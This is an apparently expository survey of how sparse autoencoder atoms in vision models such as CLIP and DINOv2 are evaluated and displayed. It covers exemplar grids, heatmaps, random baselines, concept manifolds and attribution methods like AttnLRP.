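To check the score, Pach and colleagues paid 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare pairs of grids. Each grid showed the sixteen strongest images for one neuron or atom. For each of 1,000 pairs, three people answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?", and the majority answer was used.

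The majority agreed with the score for 82.8 per cent of the pairs. Agreement was 57 per cent, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. The researchers chose the pairs so that large and small differences were about equally common. In a real dictionary, most atoms have low scores that are close together, so agreement would probably be lower for randomly picked pairs.

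The question was also about the images, and people can answer it correctly without knowing anything about the atom's other activations. The study confirms that the score matches human impressions of similarity, but it does not show whether a person can use the images to predict what else will activate an atom.

### Steering a language model with an atom

Pach and colleagues also tested whether an atom affects a model's output in the way its grid suggests. They used LLaVA, which feeds CLIP's patch tokens into a language model to answer questions about images. They inserted an SAE between CLIP and the language model and manually set one atom's activation in every token. In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of an atom whose grid showed pencils, the poem's subject first took on attributes of a pencil and then became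 a pencil.

They repeated this with 100 atoms and ten different requests, and used another language model to evaluate the outputs. The concept from the grid appeared in 48.7 per cent of outputs, and 42.4 per cent both contained the concept and fulfilled the request. An existing steering method without an SAE inserted the concept slightly more often, in 53.1 per cent of outputs, but only 35.8 per cent both contained the concept and fulfilled the request.

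A grid therefore gives some idea of an atom's effect, but often an imprecise one. Pach and colleagues mention an atom for golden retrievers that could make LLaVA talk about any kind of dog. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as CLIP does. Or the atom may stand for dogs in general and respond most strongly to golden retrievers. The sixteen images can't show which explanation is right, but images from the middle of the activation range might. Some other atoms had no clear effect on the output.

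### A different collection gives a different grid

The strongest evidence that exemplars depend on the collection they are drawn from comes from language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one collection of text but could have a different, equally obvious theme in another, so someone who had seen only one collection would have been confident in a wrong interpretation of the neuron.

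This study used text, so it can't show how often the same thing happens with images, but the mechanism doesn't depend on language. Suppose an atom in a vision model stands for yellow. In a collection of bird photographs, its grid would show yellow birds, and a viewer would probably name it after a species or a kind of plumage. In a collection of street scenes, its grid would show taxis and road signs. ImageNet is biased toward dogs, which make up 118 of its 1,000 classes. A researcher who makes grids from two or more unrelated collections can at least see when their themes disagree.

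### Random directions also give coherent grids

An older result casts doubt on grids even when the image collection is suitable. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. The images for random directions looked just as coherent, so a shared theme was no evidence that the network used the direction.

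Even an arbitrary direction can produce a grid with only one kind of image, because a trained network gives similar vectors to similar images. Parrots may form one cluster in activation space and buses another. Suppose that parrots have vectors close to (3, 1) and buses have vectors close to (1, 3), and that the collection has at least sixteen images of each. Along the arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8), a parrot scores about 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and a bus about 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, so a grid of the sixteen strongest images shows only buses. Along (0.8, 0.6), a parrot scores about 3 and a bus about 2.6, so the grid shows only parrots. In both cases, images further down the ranking would show that the other kind scores almost as high.

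In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) answered Szegedy's finding with a test that doesn't rely on a viewer's impression. They used images in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, and counted how many neurons were active in the same regions as one of the labels. They then multiplied every activation vector by a random rotation matrix Q, which turned each coordinate into a mixture of the original neurons. The next layer can undo this by multiplying by Qᵀ, the inverse of Q, so the network's predictions stay the same. After the rotation, far fewer coordinates matched a label.

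So individual neurons have a special status compared with random directions, although grids of top images don't show it. However, the experiment tested neurons rather than an SAE's atoms, which are directions chosen by a separate training procedure.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared SAE atoms with random directions in DINOv2. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, in which a corgi is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. For each atom, they found the narrowest WordNet category containing all the ImageNet classes that activate it. The atom's coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that category that activate the atom. If eight classes activate an atom and the narrowest category containing them has ten classes, its coverage is 0.8.

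Across all 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 SAE atoms had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of the same number of random vectors and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 coordinates. In the last layer examined closely, 90 atoms perfectly covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. SAE training clearly finds directions that random choice rarely finds. But 479 is only about one atom in a thousand, and the count includes atoms active for a single class, which automatically get a coverage of 1. Part of the advantage may also come from sparsity, because an atom that is inactive for most images is more likely to fit a small category than a direction along which every image has a nonzero value.

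### Comparing atoms with annotated concepts

WordNet categories are mostly kinds of object, whereas many atoms seem to stand for colours, patterns or parts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used images that people had labelled in more detail. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 atoms on the CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2 for images from two datasets. CUB contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

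They treated each atom as simply on or off in each image and compared this with the labels. The measure, called F1, combines precision, the share of the atom's images that have the attribute, with recall, the share of the attribute's images in which the atom is on:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose four birds have striped bellies, and one atom is on for two of them and no other birds. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67. A grid of its images would look perfect, because a grid indicates precision well but doesn't show recall. If a second atom is on for only the other two birds, the two atoms together have an F1 of 1.

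Klotz and colleagues therefore also matched each attribute with a small group of atoms. They picked the atom that best matched the attribute, set aside the images it accounted for, and repeated this with the remaining images until F1 stopped improving. Groups always matched the attributes better than single atoms. In one SAE for CLIP, with up to twenty atoms allowed, about half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and a few needed more than ten. An atom can belong to several groups. For example, an atom for yellow might contribute to the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

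A match could still arise only because certain properties tend to occur together in the photographs. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one property, such as whether a bird's breast is solid or striped. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object had disappeared. An atom that stands for stripes should switch on when stripes appear. Their second measure, TAPAScore, takes the average rate at which atoms switch on for an added property and subtracts any that switch off. It then adds the same calculation in reverse for the removed property. A blind check suggested that about a tenth of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter were faulty.

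The best dictionary size sometimes depended on the measure. In one type of SAE for CLIP, larger dictionaries matched the bird attributes better up to 2,048 atoms, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. In the larger dictionaries, some atoms fit the labels well without depending on the labeled property. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, whereas Pach and colleagues found the highest scores for individual atoms in their largest dictionaries. These results are compatible because a very large dictionary can have a few extremely uniform atoms and still represent most attributes poorly.

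Klotz and colleagues also checked whether each measure distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. The F1 matches were clearly worse without training, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all atoms, hardly changed. This was true both on CUB, where any two images are similar because they all show birds, and on COCO, where the scenes vary much more. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score's designers meant it for individual atoms. The average is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything, though the individual scores may still be useful for sorting the atoms of one SAE.

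Grids can show concepts that the annotations don't cover. An atom for pixelated images or Italian things would match no annotation in either collection, so it would count as a failure of the dictionary in the comparison.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

An untrained SAE is a weak baseline, so Korznikov and colleagues designed stronger ones by keeping one part of an SAE random and training the rest. In one version, the atoms stayed fixed at random directions. In another, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each atom. In a third, the atoms could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

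The main experiments used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Gemma, the third version, a restricted SAE, did almost as well as a fully trained SAE on several standard tests. In one test, a language model described each atom from its strongest text examples, then used the description to predict where the atom would be active. Its predictions were right 88 per cent of the time for the restricted SAE and 90 per cent for the fully trained one. The two SAEs also worked about equally well for editing facts in the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

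The third baseline is less random than it seems. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a different direction learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is high in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity close to zero. The version with completely fixed atoms is a cleaner test, and its results were mixed. It reproduced 57 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.55 on the editing test, compared with 0.72. The gap was much smaller on a test of how well a single atom can sort texts by topic or sentiment, at 0.69 against 0.72, and Korznikov and colleagues report that scores on the description test also stayed high.

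None of these numbers apply to vision models, but Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more general experiment on artificial data with no connection to language. They made each vector by mixing ingredients from a known set of 3,200, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on the vectors. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance. One type recovered 43 per cent of the ingredients, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common. Those three include both types that Pach and colleagues used for CLIP. If CLIP's activations are built in a similar way, its rarer concepts may have no atom of their own, even if the grids for the existing atoms look coherent.

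Korznikov and colleagues made one comparison in a vision model, between existing SAEs for four layers of a small CLIP model and an untrained, random counterpart of each. From each SAE they selected atoms active in fewer than 0.1 per cent of images, and displayed them at the four percentiles described earlier. Some trained atoms in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones. In layers 5 and 7, many trained atoms were hard to interpret, and the difference was not always obvious. They showed only pictures and did not count how often a viewer could tell a trained atom from a random one.

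## Heatmaps for 32,000 atoms of DINOv2

With a grid of exemplars, the viewer has to guess which part of each photograph activates the atom. An SAE for patch tokens gives each atom a separate activation for every square of the image, so a program can mark the active squares on the photograph. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) does this for DINOv2 with an SAE of 32,000 atoms. Fel, Wang and colleagues also published the atoms in an online browser called DinoVision.

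DINOv2 learned from unlabelled photographs, so it has no list of classes that might suggest what its atoms stand for. People use its tokens for many tasks, and Fel, Wang and colleagues looked at three: classification, segmentation (labelling each part of an image by the kind of thing it shows) and depth estimation (working out distances from a single photograph).

### Drawing an activation map

The version of DINOv2 used in the study turns a photograph into 256 patch tokens, arranged in a 16 by 16 grid, so each atom's heatmap starts as 256 numbers. A program converts each number into a colour, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, and lays it over the photograph as a transparent layer. In DinoVision, a deeper red means a stronger activation.

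On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each number covers a square of 14 by 14 pixels. When a rabbit's eye fits inside one square, the map can't show whether the atom responds to the eye or to the fur around it. Enlarging the grid adds no detail. If the program blends neighbouring values, a single step from an activation of 8 to 0 becomes a gradual fade, which can look like a soft outline of the object.

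Most of these maps would be blank. About eight atoms are active per token, so the average atom is active in one token out of 4,000, or about one token in every fifteen photographs. A useful heatmap needs a photograph that activates the atom, so heatmaps have the same selection problems as grids of exemplars. DinoVision starts from strongly activating photographs and alters their pixels to increase the activation, so its pictures, unlike exemplars, are partly synthetic.

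### Tokens without a position

DINOv2 also produces a CLS token and four register tokens for each image, all meant to hold information about the whole image. These five can't be overlaid on the photograph, so DinoVision shows them in addition to the grid, for a total of 261 tokens.

An atom that is active only on register tokens would have a blank heatmap for every photograph. To find such atoms, Fel, Wang and colleagues calculated each atom's footprint, its average activation at each of the 261 tokens over 1.4 million images. They then measured how widely the footprint was spread, using entropy. If pⱼ is the share of the footprint that falls on token j, the entropy in bits is:

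H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

An atom that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. An atom equally active on the four registers has an entropy of 2, and one equally active on all 261 tokens has an entropy of about 8.

Most atoms had a high entropy. Hundreds were active only on registers, but just one was active only on the CLS token, and it was active there in every image. The researchers looked at images for the register atoms and concluded that these atoms stand for properties of the whole scene, such as motion blur, lighting, artistic style or the distortion of a wide-angle lens. The register atoms have no heatmaps, so these names depend entirely on what the images seem to have in common.

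The footprints also revealed three atoms that are active throughout the data set and encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. In a single photograph of a rabbit on grass, the heatmap for the "bottom" atom would highlight the grass, but the average over many photographs shows that the atom does not depend on the grass.

### The map of all atoms

DinoVision displays the whole dictionary as a map with one point per atom. Larger points represent atoms that are active more often, and clicking on a point opens the atom's activation patterns. A program called UMAP finds each atom's nearest neighbours among the 768-number vectors, then arranges the points on a plane so that these neighbours stay close together.

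Points that are side by side therefore usually have similar vectors. But a plane can't preserve all the distances in a 768-dimensional space, and UMAP mainly preserves the short ones, so the width of a gap between two clusters and the position of a cluster on the map mean little. Fel, Wang and colleagues give the same warning.

Closeness on the map is also a poor guide to which atoms are active together. When the researchers drew lines between the atoms that were most often active together, the lines ran across the whole map. Across pairs of atoms, the similarity of their vectors had a correlation of only 0.28 with how often they were active together, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance. Even this weak correlation may be a by-product of the method, since the researchers note that a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well will tend to have a positive one.

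Some closely related atoms have vectors that point in almost exactly opposite directions. One pair stands for white shirts and black shirts, and another for vertical and horizontal lines. UMAP works from nearest neighbours, and opposite vectors are not near neighbours, so nothing in the method draws the two shirt atoms together, although a person would probably put them next to each other.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

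The map and the heatmaps describe one trained SAE. Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it on the same activations gives a partly different dictionary. A second browser made in the same way could therefore show different pictures, including some for atoms with no counterpart in the first. If an atom disappears when someone repeats the training, its concept is also less likely to be a unit in DINOv2 itself.

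To reduce this problem, Fel, Wang and colleagues used an archetypal SAE, a design that some of them had introduced earlier in 2025. It requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of the real activations. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those activations, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Since 1.4 million images give more than 360 million tokens, the researchers first used k-means to summarise the tokens as 128,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then:

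D = SC

The rows of C are the centres, and each row of S holds the weights for one atom. Training adjusts S and keeps C fixed.

Suppose there are only three centres, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the atom (1.5, 1). No permitted weights give (3, −1). An ordinary SAE could learn an atom in that direction if doing so reduced the error, even if no token resembled it. The constraint rules out such atoms, so there are fewer dictionaries that different runs could learn. Fel, Wang and colleagues say that this makes the dictionary reproducible and cite the earlier work as evidence. Their SAE still reproduced more than 88 per cent of the variance in the activations.

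The constraint requires an archetypal atom to be a mixture of real activations, but the atom doesn't have to resemble any of them. For example, the average of a rabbit token and a bus token is in the convex hull, but there may be no photograph that produces it. In another experiment in the same paper, moving in a straight line from one real token to another soon led to points far from any real token.

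### "Elsewhere" atoms

To find out which atoms matter for classification, Fel, Wang and colleagues used a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of DINOv2's activations. With the classifier's weights in a matrix W, the scores are:

Y = AWᵀ ≈ Z(DWᵀ)

Each entry of the matrix DWᵀ is how much one unit of an atom's activation adds to a class's score. Multiplying the entry by the atom's average activation gives the atom's importance for that class.

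For the class "rabbit", one of the three most important atoms is active across most of the image except on the rabbit. The researchers found similar atoms for foxes and cats, and call all of these "Elsewhere" atoms. In a blog post about the paper, Fel, Wang and colleagues write that each ImageNet class tends to have two dominant atoms, one active on the object and one active everywhere else. The paper refers only to "a wide range" of classes, and neither source gives a count.

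A heatmap can mislead viewers about an atom's concept, because people usually assume that the bright region shows it. In a photograph of a rabbit in a meadow, the Elsewhere atom's heatmap is bright on the meadow and dark on the rabbit, so a viewer would probably name the atom "grass" and might conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings. Some classifiers do rely on surroundings, such as the one in the CRAFT experiment that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, and a heatmap for a real snow atom could look much like the Elsewhere atom's.

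In a meadow with no animal, an atom for grass would stay active, but an Elsewhere atom would not. Fel, Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding random parts of a photograph, with 8,000 versions for each explanation, and recording how active the atom was each time. The animal was the region that mattered most for the atom's activation, even though the atom is inactive there.

Self-attention makes this possible. The classifier can use the result because it works with the average of all the patch tokens, together with the CLS token. Suppose a rabbit covers 56 of the 256 patches. An atom for rabbits activates at 2 on those patches, and the Elsewhere atom activates at 1 on the other 200. The rabbit atom's average is 112/256, or about 0.44, and the Elsewhere atom's is 200/256, or about 0.78. Averaging removes all information about position, so if both atoms are equally aligned with the class "rabbit",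 the Elsewhere atom adds more to the score.

Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret the atoms as a kind of learned negation, meaning "not the object, but the object exists". They also suggest that spreading the evidence over the image helps the classifier when something partly hides the object. The same heatmaps would also fit a simpler explanation. Attention may spread information about the rabbit over the whole image, and the SAE may need separate atoms for tokens on and off the rabbit because the two groups differ in other ways. The masking experiment shows that the atom depends on the animal but can't show whether DINOv2 represents anything like "not". Under either explanation, the viewer needs to know which pixels cause the activation as well as where the atom is active.

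### Segmentation and depth

The 50 most important atoms for segmentation were all active along the edges of objects. Their heatmaps show thin bands around animals' limbs, towers or the spines of a sea urchin. Many of these atoms are close together on the UMAP map. The researchers also compared the atoms' vectors without using the map, and found that those of the 100 most important atoms were more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen atoms and occupied fewer dimensions.

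The abstract on the ICLR website makes the stronger claim that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. The later version of the paper leaves that word out, which seems right, since a list of the top 50 atoms can't rule out contributions from the other 31,950. The heatmaps also can't show how precisely the atoms follow an edge, because the thinnest possible band is one patch wide.

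Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation or depth estimation did. This may be due more to the classifier than to DINOv2, because a classifier for 1,000 classes has many more outputs, each of which could depend on different atoms.

Heatmaps were less useful for depth. An atom that is active on a row of houses might respond to the houses, to their shadows or to the lines of their roofs as they recede into the distance. Fel, Wang and colleagues therefore changed the photographs in five ways and measured how the 100 most important depth atoms responded:

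- a local median filter, which weakens shadows
- a blur over the whole image, which removes fine detail
- a high-pass filter, which keeps sharp changes and so emphasises geometric patterns
- a filter that preserves contours
- a geometric warp, which distorts perspective

The atoms fell into three groups. Some responded mainly to the warp and the high-pass filter, and the researchers concluded that they detect perspective. A second group was sensitive mostly to the median filter, which suggested that they detect shadows. The third was sensitive to both the median filter and the blur, which suggested that they detect changes in texture, such as the transition from a sharp foreground to a blurred background. People use all three cues to judge distance. According to the blog post, however, most of the atoms had mixed sensitivities. The boundary between the last two groups is also uncertain, because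 a median filter removes texture as well as shadows.

### One concept spread over several atoms

The bird attributes in the previous section matched groups of atoms better than single atoms. The two shirt atoms are a simpler case of one attribute being split across more than one atom. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two atoms to represent a scale from black to white, and each atom's heatmap shows half of that scale.

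Some concepts vary in more complicated ways. Suppose a model represents hue as a position on a circle, so that a patch whose colour is at angle θ on the colour wheel has the vector (cos θ, sin θ). Four atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), can reproduce every hue exactly with no more than two active at once. The first atom is most active for red, less active for orange and yellow, and inactive for green and blue. A viewer who saw its heatmap would call it "red" and couldn't tell that it belongs to a circle.

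Rotating all four atoms by 45 degrees gives a second dictionary that reproduces the hues just as well, but its atoms' strongest exemplars are orange, green, blue and pink instead of red, yellow-green, turquoise and violet. Two training runs could produce these two dictionaries even if the model represented colour in only one way. The archetypal constraint wouldn't prevent this, because all eight atoms are real activations.

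Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem in detail. A manifold, in this context, is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as the circle of hues. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms covers the whole shape, and the same atoms are active everywhere on it.
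- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own piece of the shape, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many atoms overlap, and no small group is enough to reproduce the shape.

The researchers first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active atoms per data point. Fewer active atoms shattered the shapes, and more diluted them. The researchers then tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. They took concepts with a natural order, such as years, temperatures and days of the week, and counted how many atoms it took to reproduce each shape. It took many more atoms than the number of dimensions, so these SAEs were in the diluted state. Some of the atoms for years were active for every year with a particular final digit, and others for a particular decade.

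Bhalla and colleagues also looked for ways to find the atoms that belong together. They took three atoms each for colours, days and temperatures and tried to recover the three groups. The similarity of the atoms' vectors failed to separate them. Better results came from a statistical model of which atoms are active at the same time:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how common the atom is. After allowing for all the other atoms, Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be active when the other isn't. Pairs of atoms from the same concept had strong values of Jᵢⱼ, both positive and negative.

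If the same is true of vision models, the atoms for one concept could be scattered across DinoVision's map, because the map places atoms by the similarity of their vectors. The links between atoms that are often active together would help readers find the atoms for some concepts but would miss shattered concepts, whose atoms are rarely active at the same time. Nine atoms from a language model are little evidence for this, but the weak correlation of 0.28 in DINOv2 also suggests it.

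The type of SAE also affects how a concept splits across atoms. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that in an SAE with a ReLU encoder, each atom is active for every vector on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents the time of day along a line from noon to midnight. An atom active at dusk must then also be active all the way to one end of the line, so no single atom can represent dusk alone. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations can separate concepts by angle, but they work best if every concept needs the same number of atoms. Switching SAE types can therefore reveal some concepts and hide others.

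### The Minkowski hypothesis

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a different account of DINOv2's tokens, in which a concept is a region rather than a direction. Each token is a sum of several weighted averages. One average might place it among animals, close to "rabbit", another among colours, close to "brown", and a third among textures, close to "fluffy". They call the landmarks archetypes and the groups of landmarks tiles. In symbols:

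x = Σ zᵢAᵢ

The sum is over the few active tiles. The rows of Aᵢ are the archetypes in tile i, and zᵢ holds their weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum, hence the name "Minkowski Representation Hypothesis".

For example, suppose the animal tile has the archetypes rabbit (4, 0) and fox (2, 0), and the colour tile has brown (0, 1) and white (0, 3). A token that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter fox, and halfway between brown and white, has the vector (3.5, 0) + (0, 2) = (3.5, 2). With ordinary atoms, a higher activation always means more of the concept. In this account, that stops being true once a token reaches the archetype, because nothing can be more than 100 per cent rabbit.

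The hypothesis is partly based on how attention works. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the results from its heads. The output therefore has the form that the hypothesis describes. But these vectors come from the image itself and change from one photograph to the next, so the argument doesn't provide a fixed list of archetypes that a browser could display.

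Fel, Wang and colleagues report three experiments on the last layer of DINOv2, which they describe as preliminary. In the first, paths through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to real tokens, unlike the straight lines between tokens. This is unsurprising, since such a path runs from one real token to the next. In the second, they reconstructed each image's tokens as weighted averages of archetypes, and about ten archetypes per image were enough to match the SAE's error. This is impressive for such a restricted method, but those ten only have to describe one image, while an SAE's dictionary has to work for all images. In the third, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be used together, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers acknowledge that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

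They also prove that the tiles can't generally be recovered from one layer's activations. For example, a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical segment of length 2. Replacing the horizontal segment with two, of lengths 1 and 3, gives the same rectangle. If the hypothesis is correct, pictures of individual archetypes would have the same problem as pictures of individual atoms, because different sets of archetypes could explain the same tokens. The researchers suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between these sets.

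### Heatmaps for groups of atoms

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues give a more practical answer in *Structuring Sparsity*. They learn atoms in groups called blocks and treat each block as one concept. In two of their three methods, the model keeps only the blocks with the largest overall activation, measured for block g by the norm of its activation vector, ‖z_g‖. Within an active block, the activations can take any values, including negative ones.

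Each block has two heatmaps. The first uses one colour to show ‖z_g‖ for every patch, like the heatmap of an ordinary atom. The second shows the first three principal components of the block's contributions across many images as amounts of red, green and blue. Patches with the same hue are at the same place within the concept.

Suppose a block contributes (3, 0) to one patch and (0, 3) to another. Both contributions have length 3, so the first heatmap gives the two patches the same shade, but the second gives them different hues. In one published example, a single SAE atom marks a rabbit's face as one red area, while a block for the face gives the nose and the eyes different colours. A viewer has to compare patches to learn what a change in hue represents, because the hues have no meaning of their own. For a block that covers cabbages and cauliflowers, the researchers also made synthetic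 images for points along a path through the block, and the images change gradually from leaves to florets.

The researchers trained these blocks on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and counted how many bits blocks and ordinary atoms each need to record the activations to a given accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits to record which atoms are active because there are fewer possible combinations. Recording which two of eight atoms are active takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. If the eight atoms form four pairs, recording which pair is active takes only 2 bits. Larger blocks need more bits for the values inside them, and the total was lowest for blocks of two to four atoms. When the researchers allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

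With 64 active blocks, the heatmaps for blocks of four atoms were also about five times smoother than those for single atoms. But 64 blocks of four can use 256 activations at a time, compared with 64 for single atoms, so the two descriptions weren't equally sparse. A smoother map also isn't necessarily more accurate.

A test with computer graphics gives better evidence that some blocks stand for real properties. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. They searched for blocks that changed with the light and found one that followed the scene's brightness and another that followed the amount of shadow. The first block's activation matched the known brightness at every height of the sun and for every object. They picked the blocks using the same twelve models, so the match might be less close on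 new objects.

This test also avoids a weakness of the coloured heatmaps, because the researchers knew what had changed in the scene. The heatmaps have colour only where a block is active, so if a block represented an Elsewhere concept, the colours would cover the meadow and leave out the rabbit.

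## When an atom fires away from what triggers it

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, labeled an atom in CLIP's image encoder "Despair". In one photograph, this atom is most active on a patch of background floor, so an activation map would highlight that patch. When the researchers estimated which parts of the photograph had contributed to the activation, the heatmap instead marked some spilled pills. They write that the atom is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. They base this on heatmaps and exemplars, and report no experiment in which they hid the pills or the face and measured the activation again.

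An atom is called non-local if the patches where it fires most strongly lie away from what triggers it. The "Elsewhere" atoms of DINOv2 fit this description.

### How the evidence reaches another patch

The evidence travels through self-attention. In each attention layer, every token j receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens:

oⱼ = aⱼ₁v₁ + aⱼ₂v₂ + aⱼ₃v₃ + …

The vector vᵢ carries information from token i, and the weight aⱼᵢ sets how much of it reaches token j. The layer adds the result to token j. If the floor token's weights are 0.5 for the pills, 0.3 for the face and 0.2 for itself, most of what it receives describes other parts of the photograph. The next layer mixes the tokens again. CLIP's training compares the caption with a single vector for the whole image, so it doesn't penalize a late patch token that no longer describes its own square.

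Earlier research, summarised in *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), suggests why the floor in particular might hold the information. Large vision transformers tend to produce a few outlier patch tokens with exceptionally long vectors, mostly in plain areas such as backgrounds. These tokens retain little detail about their own patch but contain enough information about the whole image to classify it well. The floor token may be one of them, though Han and colleagues don't say.

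### Locating atoms by activation

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) use activation maps to display the atoms of PatchSAE, an SAE for CLIP. They trained PatchSAE, which has 49,152 atoms, on the second-to-last layer of a CLIP model that divides each image into 14 by 14 patches. To display an atom, they multiply each patch of the photograph by the atom's activation there, so inactive patches go dark and active ones stay visible. The masks leave yellow flowers visible in one photograph and a hen in another, and Lim and colleagues describe the visible patches as those that contribute to the concept. For "Despair", the same procedure would leave the floor visible and darken the pills.

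PatchSAE's main findings don't depend on these masks, because they don't require an atom to be active on the object it stands for. Lim and colleagues studied what changes when CLIP adapts to a new task through a few extra learned tokens. They counted how many patches activated each atom in images of each class, and found that mostly the same atoms were active before and after adaptation. They concluded that adaptation mainly changes how the model connects existing atoms to classes. They also found that removing the atoms most often active for each class reduced CLIP's accuracy far more than removing the same number of random atoms.

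### Tracing an activation back to the photograph

Han and colleagues display an atom by its effective receptive field, an attribution map for one activation. A receptive field is the part of the image that could influence a unit. In a vision transformer this is the whole image from the first attention layer onward, so the word "effective" restricts it to the patches that did contribute. If A(p | zₖ, I) is the estimated contribution of input patch p to the activation zₖ in image I, then:

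ERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I)) : p in I}

To compute it, a program starts at the token where the atom is most active and works back through the SAE's encoder, then through the transformer to the input patches. The encoder step is easy because the gradient of an active atom with respect to the token is the atom's column of encoder weights. The transformer step is harder, and different attribution methods produce different results for it.

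A plain gradient can miss important evidence because it measures only the effect of slight changes to the pixels. Suppose the "Despair" activation rises steadily from 0 when the pills are invisible to 4 when they are half visible, then stays at 4. In the photograph the pills are fully visible, so a slight change has no effect and the gradient is 0. The map would leave the pills dark, although removing them would reduce the activation from 4 to 0. Gradients in deep networks also vary erratically, which makes the heatmaps noisy.

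Integrated gradients deal with the first problem by averaging the gradient over a series of images that runs from a baseline b, often a blank image, to the photograph x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂z/∂xᵢ along the way

In the example, the gradient is 8 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 4 and the visibility changes by 1, so the pills get an attribution of 4, which is the whole activation. The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, any black pixel gets an attribution of 0, because xᵢ − bᵢ is 0, even if the atom responds to black things.

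*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced attention-aware relevance propagation, which divides the activation among the inputs, one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 2 and 4 to an output of 6, they receive a third and two thirds of that output's relevance. Attention multiplies a weight aⱼᵢ by a vector vᵢ, and neither has any effect without the other, so AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. In the floor example, the vectors' half leads back mainly to the pills and the face. The weights' half leads back to all the tokens that determined the weights, including the floor token. An AttnLRP map can therefore colour the floor even if the floor contains no evidence of despair.

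Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. They replaced patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. A larger area means the method ranked the patches better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.80 |
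| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| KernelSHAP, which hides many sets of patches and fits a linear model | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with a noise-reducing rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the same rule | 6.19 |

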